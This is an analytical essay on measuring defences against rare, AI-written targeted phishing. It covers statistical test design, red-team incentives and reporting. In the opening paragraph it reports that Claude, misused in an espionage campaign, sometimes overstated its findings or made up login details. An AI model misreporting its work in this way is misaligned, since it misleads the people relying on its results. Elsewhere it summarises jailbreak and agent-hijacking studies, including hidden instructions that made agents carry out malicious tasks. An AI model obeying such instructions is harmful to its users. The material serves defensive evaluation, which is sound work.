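In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company said the attackers used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per target. It also reported that Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or made up login details, so the attackers had to check its results.

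This was a large saving, but smaller than the hundredfold one in the break-even example. If people still do 10% to 20% of the same work, their effort per target falls by a factor of five to ten. A $50 attack would then cost $5 to $10 plus computing, and at a 5% success rate each success would have to yield $100 to $200 just to cover the labour. Thirty targets is also far fewer than a bulk attack would have. The figures are Anthropic's estimates for one campaign that it happened to catch. Models have become much more capable since, so the human share may well be lower now.

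### What defenders gain

Defenders can use AI too. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails, including all nine that experts had written. The ten it missed were all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails from public databases, whereas the usual worry is that targeted attacks are harder to catch. However, one tool had written 301 of the emails, so they may have shared weaknesses that another attacker's emails would lack. The model raised no false alarms, but only 18 of the emails were legitimate. By the calculation in the previous section, its false alarm rate could therefore be as high as 15%, and a filter with a rate anywhere near that would be useless.

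Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, takes up the wider question of what happens if AI produces huge numbers of attacks that all differ. Today, copies of one attack typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. Independent attacks give the attacker many separate chances. If a target has n defences, each of which fails with probability p, and N independent attacks arrive, then

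chance of at least one break-in = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

The chance that an attack gets past all n defences, pⁿ, shrinks quickly as defences are added, which favours the defender. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 0.1% chance of producing a break-in. Each tenfold increase in attacks requires about three more defences of the same quality to keep the chance at 0.1%.

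Attackers who learn are more dangerous, since a defence they have broken once may stay broken. The defender then depends on noticing them in time. In Lohn's example, a target has 15 defences, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed. Even 100,000 attackers together have less than a 5% chance of achieving one break-in. But if the chance of noticing each attempt falls to 2.5%, a break-in is almost certain by the same formula.

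This is a mathematical model without data, and it assumes that the defences fail independently. An email that persuades an employee to approve a payment may get past several defences at once, because the employee is authorised to do what the attacker wants. Defences that limit the damage after someone has been fooled are more likely to fail independently of the email filter. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the German study's researchers work, recommends such defences on the assumption that some accounts will eventually be compromised.

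### Counting attacks that share no text

If every victim receives a different message, testers can no longer measure an attack's reach by counting identical copies. For example, if one campaign sends the same email to 100,000 people and another sends a different email to each of 3,000 people, testers would count 100,000 copies of the first campaign's email but only one copy of each email in the second.

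| What testers count | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Different messages | 1 | 3,000 |
| Messages that reached at least 50 people | 1 | 0 |
| Recipients | 100,000 | 3,000 |

A test set that includes each different message once would consist almost entirely of the smaller campaign, while one that includes only widespread messages would leave it out. Antivirus testers dealt with a similar problem by grouping files into families. Emails that AI has written separately may have no text in common, so testers have to group them by something else.

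The attacker's infrastructure, such as the websites and accounts behind the messages, is probably the best starting point for grouping them, because it costs more to vary than the text. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending domains cost one cent per email, assuming about 100 emails share each domain. A separate domain for every victim would therefore cost about a dollar, many times the price of the text. In the German test, the AI wrote more than 3,000 different emails but chose their senders from a short list of invented people and organisations, which would have linked the emails. Grouping by infrastructure can still go wrong, because unrelated criminals may rent the same servers and a careful spy may use new ones for each target.

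Grouping by objective means collecting messages that ask for the same thing, such as a password or a change of bank details. This works however the messages are worded, but it can't separate two criminals who want the same thing. Grouping by victim can show patterns that the other two methods can miss, such as 40 unrelated-looking messages sent to one company's accountants in a month. Testers could treat messages as one campaign if they match in at least two of these ways, and measure the campaign's reach by its number of recipients.

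When an AI system personalises a campaign at three cents per person, the effort is close to that of a bulk attack, but each message the filter receives looks like a targeted one. Testers would benefit from recording effort and appearance separately, because effort affects how many such messages will arrive and appearance affects how many the filter will stop.

### What would show that it has happened

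One way to tell whether AI is making targeted attacks common is to measure the share of harmful messages that contain facts someone had to look up about the recipient, beyond the name and employer that mailing software can insert. A rise in AI-written email would not be enough evidence, since a criminal can use AI to write one generic message. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails and is linked to 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells email protection, which may bias its estimate, but an email provider could repeat such a count every quarter on the same mailboxes with the same definition. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would be hard to explain unless personalising messages had become easier.

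Herley's theory also predicts that while targeted attacks are expensive, they will fall mainly on people and firms that are visibly worth a lot. If AI has made them cheap, researched attacks should begin to reach small shops and ordinary employees, and the typical loss per successful attack should fall even as the number of victims rises. Insurers, banks and the police could look for this in their claims and fraud reports if they record whether the attacker had researched the victim. If researched messages multiply but the losses they cause do not, the likeliest explanations are that filters are stopping the messages or that attackers still can't collect the money.

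When AI companies find a malicious operation, they can use evidence that nobody else has to count its targets and estimate how much human work went into each, as Anthropic did in 2025. A series of operations with hundreds or thousands of targets, and only a few minutes of human work per target, would be the most direct sign that the need for human work no longer keeps targeted attacks rare.

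## How to design a test that finds rare targeted attacks

Nobody knows how many targeted attacks an organisation will face next year, so a tester needs a plan that still works if their estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the million attacks in the earlier example are one year's attacks on a bank's email. The bank's defence is a filter and an AI assistant that reads messages and can act on them. As before, 100 of the attacks are targeted, a missed targeted attack costs $1 million and a missed bulk attack costs $100.

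A sensible plan for this bank takes something from each of the four views on choosing test attacks.

| Step | View it serves |
|---|---|
| Divide the attacks into strata | Attacker and stakes |
| Divide the budget between the strata | Reach, stakes and statistical estimation |
| Sample the bank's real email | Reach and statistical estimation |
| Have red teams attack the defence | Search for the worst attack |
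| Send harmless messages that resemble the attacks | Reach |
| Decide when to stop | Search for the worst attack and statistical estimation |
| Report each stratum separately | All four |

### Dividing the attacks into strata

The bank sorts possible attacks by who would send them, what the sender wants and who would receive them. It might end up with four strata:

| Stratum | Attacker | Objective | Victim |
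|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | Anyone | Passwords and small payments | Any employee |
| Payment fraud | Criminal group | Redirecting a large payment | Payments staff |
| Espionage | Foreign state | Copying confidential files | Executives |
| Assistant hijacking | Criminal with a supplier's stolen account | Obtaining customer records | The AI assistant |

Two attacks can share a stratum if missing either would do about the same harm and the defence is about equally likely to stop them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, shows why the attacker's objective matters. Hidden instructions got an AI agent to carry out five malicious tasks 57% of the time on average, though the rate was far higher for some tasks and far lower for others. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding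 a ransom, so the average combined trivial failures with ones that could ruin someone.

A separate stratum for every combination of four attackers, four objectives and five kinds of victim would mean 80 strata, and the bank could not afford enough cases to fill them. Even seven cases in a stratum would give only a rough estimate of the defence's catch rate. If the defence stopped all seven, the exact 95% interval would still run from 59% to 100%.

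### Dividing the budget

If testers draw 1,000 cases in proportion to how often each type of attack occurs, the sample will contain 0.1 targeted attacks on average, and nine in ten such samples will contain none. The bank would learn almost nothing about the attacks that cause nearly all of its losses.

Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of cases so that the estimate of a total is as precise as possible. Here the total is the bank's expected loss. For each stratum, N is the number of attacks the bank expects, h is the loss from one miss, and σ is the standard deviation of the result of a single attack. If the defence misses a share m of the attacks, σ is √(m(1 − m)). With n test cases in each stratum, the estimated loss has

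variance = Σ (N × h × σ)² ÷ n

Adding one case to a stratum reduces that stratum's term by about (N × h × σ)² ÷ n². The division of cases among strata is best when n is proportional to N × h × σ, because an extra case would then reduce the term by about the same amount in every stratum.

| | Bulk | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks expected (N) | 999,900 | 100 |
| Loss per miss (h) | $100 | $1 million |
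| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.032 | 0.4 |
| N × h × σ | $3.2 million | $40 million |
| Share of 1,000 cases | 73 | 927 |

The 927 cases can't be copies of 100 attacks. Testers write them to represent the many targeted attacks that the bank could plausibly receive.

Targeted cases are expensive to write. If each case in a stratum costs c, the best n is proportional to N × h × σ ÷ √c. If a targeted case costs 50 times as much as a bulk one, a budget that would pay for 1,000 bulk cases buys about 20 targeted cases and 11 bulk ones. The targeted cases still take about 99% of the money, but because there are far fewer of them, the standard error of the estimated loss rises from about $1.4 million to $9 million, which is still tolerable for a loss of around $80 million.

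The bank's figure for the loss from missing a targeted attack is the least reliable number in the calculation. The next table shows how many cases each stratum would get if that figure were a tenth as large or ten times as large.

| Assumed loss per targeted miss | If all cases cost the same | If a targeted case costs 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 559 targeted, 441 bulk | 18 targeted, 101 bulk |
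| $1 million | 927 targeted, 73 bulk | 20 targeted, 11 bulk |
| $10 million | 992 targeted, 8 bulk | 20 targeted, 1 bulk |

If the true loss is $1 million, assuming either of the wrong figures makes the standard error about 24% larger than necessary when all cases cost the same, and only about 4% larger when targeted cases are expensive. A rough guess is good enough for dividing the budget, but may not be for choosing between two products. The same table applies if the number of targeted attacks is wrong by a factor of ten, because the formula multiplies N by h. If AI made targeted attacks on the bank ten times as common, the bank would divide its budget as in the last row.

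The bank also has to guess the standard deviation before the test, but it lies between 0.3 and 0.5 for any miss rate between 10% and 90%. A more serious problem is that 11 bulk cases can't confirm a catch rate of 99.9%. The formula assigns so few because bulk misses cost the bank so little. The bank could take the bulk rate from a published test or run more bulk cases, since 300 of them cost no more than six targeted ones.

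### Sampling the bank's real email

The bank can estimate the number of targeted attacks from its own email. Reading messages at random would take far too long, as the Berkeley laboratory's records showed. Instead, a program can give every delivered message a risk score, and reviewers can read a larger share of the high-scoring messages than of the rest.

The reviewers then have to correct for the uneven sample. If a message had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, it stands for 50 messages. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which two statisticians published in 1952, adds up these weights:

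estimated number of attacks = Σ yᵢ ÷ πᵢ

The sum runs over the messages that reviewers read. For each message i, y is 1 if it was a targeted attack and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the draw would select it. The correction resembles the weights in importance sampling, except that every message here is one that the bank really received. Suppose that the filter let through about 1.1 million messages in a year:

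| Risk score | Messages | Chance of selection | Read | Targeted attacks found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 500 | 15 | 30 |
| Medium | 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 2,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Low | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,101,000 | | 3,500 | 16 | 80 |

Without the weights, scaling up from 16 attacks in 3,500 messages would give an estimate of about 5,000 attacks in the year's email. The weighted estimate of 80 is much better, but its standard error is about 50, mostly because of the single attack with a medium score. If that message had not been sampled, the estimate would have been 30.

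It would be a mistake to stop reading low-score messages to save money, even though reviewers found no attacks in them. A careful attacker tries to make a message look ordinary, so the attacks that the scoring program handles worst are likely to have low scores. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 messages still allows for up to about 3,000 attacks among the million. If reviewers had read no low-score messages, the bank would have no upper limit at all.

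The chance of selecting each message also has to be known in advance, so a computer should make the draw and record the chance for each message. Analysts should still open messages that look odd, but the bank should count what they find separately, because nobody can say how likely an analyst was to pick a particular message. The bank can plant some attacks to check how many its reviewers recognise.

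### Choosing and paying the red teams

Sampling can only find attacks that people have already sent. To look for others, the bank hires red teams to attack the defence adaptively. The red teamers' incentives matter a good deal. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could set up such a team. The developer would hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and add the participants of a public competition. Contractors would get a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, while participants would be paid only for successes. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, because a shareholder could profit from a finding of low risk.

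Clymer and colleagues would also drop contractors who perform much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. For rare attacks this could backfire, since the person with the fewest successes may be the only one looking somewhere unusual. Paying a bonus for each new type of success would be safer. The bank should also hire at least two teams with different backgrounds and keep them from sharing notes until all have finished.

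How skilled the teams need to be depends on the attacker. The safety case assumes a novice with less than $30,000, so a team of experts would probably do better than the real attackers, and the developer can treat its result as a cautious estimate. But a foreign state attacking a bank may have better people and more time than any team the bank can hire, so a team's failure to get in is only weak evidence that the bank is secure against that state.

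The bank can make the result more useful by recording how long each success took. Clymer and colleagues plot the number of harmful requests that each tester gets the model to fulfil against the hours the tester has spent. Account bans would interrupt such a test, so Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when the system would have banned them and adding the time an attacker would need to get a new account to the tester's hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly compares the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took the institute's experts 40 times as much effort as the other.

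### Graded difficulty, repeated attempts and fresh cases

The bank can learn from the hours how much work a success took the team, but not how good an attack has to be to succeed. To find that out, testers can write each scenario at several levels of difficulty, as SE Labs does, and count all the versions as one case when they calculate an interval.

A tester who tries only one version of an attack can badly underestimate the risk. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two families of automated jailbreak on three open models, using several variants of each family with different attacker-controlled settings. The share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share for the best single variant.

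Testers should also repeat each attack. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The bank should base the number of attempts on how many a real attacker could make before someone noticed. If the assistant raises an alarm after ten suspicious messages, results for 200 attempts won't reflect what a real attacker could do.

If the bank is comparing several products, it may save money by developing attacks against the most robust one first and reusing them on the rest. Attacks that beat robust models often work on weaker ones too, though CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports no such pattern from weaker models to robust ones. Before ranking the products, the bank would also have to develop some attacks specifically for each of the other products, or the comparison would be unfair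 to the most robust one.

For automated attacks, the bank can use a short trial to decide how to divide its computing budget. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts of rare failures also helped them allocate computing power between red-teaming models. An attack program that looks mediocre after 100 queries may be more likely than the others to succeed over 100,000.

An attack that succeeds during the search may also depend on details of the scenario in which the team found it. CAISI guarded against this in its 2025 experiment by developing attacks on a random subset of an agent's tasks and measuring them on tasks it had held back. Attacks that CAISI built for one simulated workplace also succeeded in three other settings. The bank should also hold back some scenarios and count only the results on those.

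Developers should not see those scenarios either, because they can then train the system to pass the test without making it safer. In 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, began a testing programme that uses data withheld from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme's early work concerns models that interpret images as well as text.

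However, the developer also has to fix the weaknesses the red teams find, and can't do so without some evidence of them. One solution is to write four versions of each attack, disclose one and keep three secret. If the repaired defence stops the disclosed version but misses the other three, the developer has fixed only the example. The disclosed case can still show whether the weakness has returned, but measuring the catch rate requires a new case.

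### Harmless messages for comparison

A defence could stop every payment fraud by blocking every message about bank details. To detect this, testers can write a harmless counterpart for each targeted attack. If the attack is a fake supplier's request to change an account number, the counterpart is a real supplier's request to do the same, with similar wording and equally little warning.

The bank can then score the messages in pairs to test whether the defence can tell a targeted attack from normal business. A pair counts as a success only if the defence stops the attack and lets its twin through. A filter that treats both messages alike scores zero, however strict it is. A filter that blocks each message at random with probability q succeeds on q × (1 − q) of the pairs, which is at most a quarter.

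Twins are deliberately difficult, so the bank can't apply their false alarm rate to all its email. If the defence blocks three of 20 genuine requests to change bank details, and the bank receives 2,000 such requests a year, it should expect the defence to block about 300 of them. The bank needs a random sample of ordinary messages to estimate the false alarm rate for its other email.

### Deciding when to stop

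A red team can always look for one more attack. Statisticians have a way to estimate whether it would find anything new, which Alan Turing reportedly developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing by treating each type of program behaviour as a species and each test as an animal that an ecologist happens to see. The Good-Turing estimate is

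chance that the next finding is of a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of findings so far and f₁ is the number of types that have turned up exactly once. If many types have turned up only once, there are probably more that haven't turned up at all.

Suppose the payment fraud team has made 60 successful attacks of 15 types, and six of those types occurred only once. The chance that the next success is of a new type is about 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. If each success costs $2,000 of the team's time, the next new type will cost about $20,000 to find. A single missed targeted attack costs the bank $1 million, and the bank should keep testing if it expects finding a new type to prevent more than $20,000 in losses.

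By this rule, the bank would stop only when the estimate fell below $2,000 ÷ $1 million, or 0.2%. Even if only one type had occurred just once, reaching that threshold would take 500 successes. The testing budget will usually run out first, and the bank should then report the 10% rather than claim that the search was complete.

The estimate is rough when there are few findings. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n for n findings, so with 60 findings the typical error could be as large as 13 percentage points. With 2,500 findings, it would be at most two points.

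A related calculation applies when no attack has succeeded. If testers sort every response by type, including the failures, a first success would be a new type. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the Good-Turing estimate is then an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error. If 2,000 attempts have failed and ten types of response occurred once, the bound is 10/2,000, or 0.5%. The rule of three gives a tighter bound of 0.15%, so it is often the better choice for a simple pass-or-fail test. It also doesn't depend on how testers sort the responses.

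The stopping rule fails when testers think alike, because the formula treats findings as random draws from everything an attacker might discover. People with the same training tend to look in the same places. Suppose ten testers share one automated tool and report 60 successes of four types, each found many times. No type occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the tool may miss dozens of other types. A team that finds one good trick and submits 50 variations of it also makes the estimate misleadingly low, because n rises while f₁ does not.

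The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours. A tester who sorted successful attacks by strategy would see a few types repeatedly, but would find a new type almost every time if they sorted by wording instead. The bank should define the types before the search begins, preferably by the weakness a developer would have to repair.

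The best check is to bring in a second team that has not seen the first team's results. If the first team's estimate was that 2% of further successes would be of new types, but seven of the second team's 20 successes are, the estimate was far too low for attackers who think like the second team. The bank should then continue testing and calculate a separate estimate for each team. Counting each type at most once per tester limits the effect of one person's favourite trick.

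### What the evaluation institutes recommend

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 supports several parts of this plan, but most of the newer documents concern a different kind of test. A network of ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, published advice for outside testers in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends deciding what to measure before choosing a test. It also favours varying the test items, checking that there are enough of them to detect a difference, and keeping the questions or answers private. Where a program grades the responses, testers should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. With only a few dozen targeted cases, the bank can have people read every result.

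The network explicitly leaves out red teaming and most issues specific to AI agents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a January 2026 US draft that likewise covers only automated benchmarks. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test later. Starting with benchmarks is understandable, because they are cheap and many new testers will begin with them. The network warns that automation can push testers towards whatever a machine can easily score. For a bank, that could mean many bulk attacks and few targeted ones.

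NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October, is closer to the bank's needs because it sets out a four-stage method for building a test around one organisation's objectives. It is meant for every kind of AI system and purpose, so the bank would still have to define the attackers and losses to test for.

The closest match is an older document, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from early 2025. It asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. It also recommends that outsiders gather or assess the evidence, and that developers test again regularly as new jailbreaks appear. The bank could follow all of this advice and still spend its budget on the wrong attacks, so it also needs the allocation.

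### Reporting the results

Suppose that the bank pays for 20 scenarios in each of its three targeted strata and 300 bulk cases. Testers make ten attempts at each targeted scenario, whatever happens on the first. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Stratum | Scenarios | Attempts | Stopped on first attempt | 95% interval | Broken within ten attempts | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
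| Bulk | 300 | 300 | 300 (100%) | 98.8% to 100% | Not repeated | 0 of 300 |
| Payment fraud | 20 | 200 | 6 (30%) | 12% to 54% | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Espionage | 20 | 200 | 4 (20%) | 6% to 44% | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Assistant hijacking | 20 | 200 | 2 (10%) | 1% to 32% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Malicious insider | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Unknown | Not tested | Not tested |
| Attack by telephone | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Unknown | Not tested | Not tested |

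The intervals are based on the number of scenarios, not attempts, because ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent cases. The intervals for the three targeted strata overlap heavily, so the bank has no good evidence that payment fraud is easier to stop than assistant hijacking. It does have strong evidence that each is much harder to stop than a bulk attack.

A single score would hide this. The defence stopped 312 of 360 scenarios (87%) on the first attempt, but that figure depends mostly on how many bulk cases the bank chose to include. Weighting the strata by volume would give a catch rate of 99.99% from the same results.

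Next to the table, the bank should give the date, the version of the defence, the hours each team spent and what the teams knew in advance. It should also give the number of scenarios the developer had seen and the stopping estimate for each team. For the bulk stratum, it might add the rate from a larger published test.

The table includes the two untested rows because a reader who saw only the first four would probably assume that the bank had no other attackers to worry about. Seeing the row for malicious insiders, a director can ask why nobody tested defences against them and what it would cost to do so next year.
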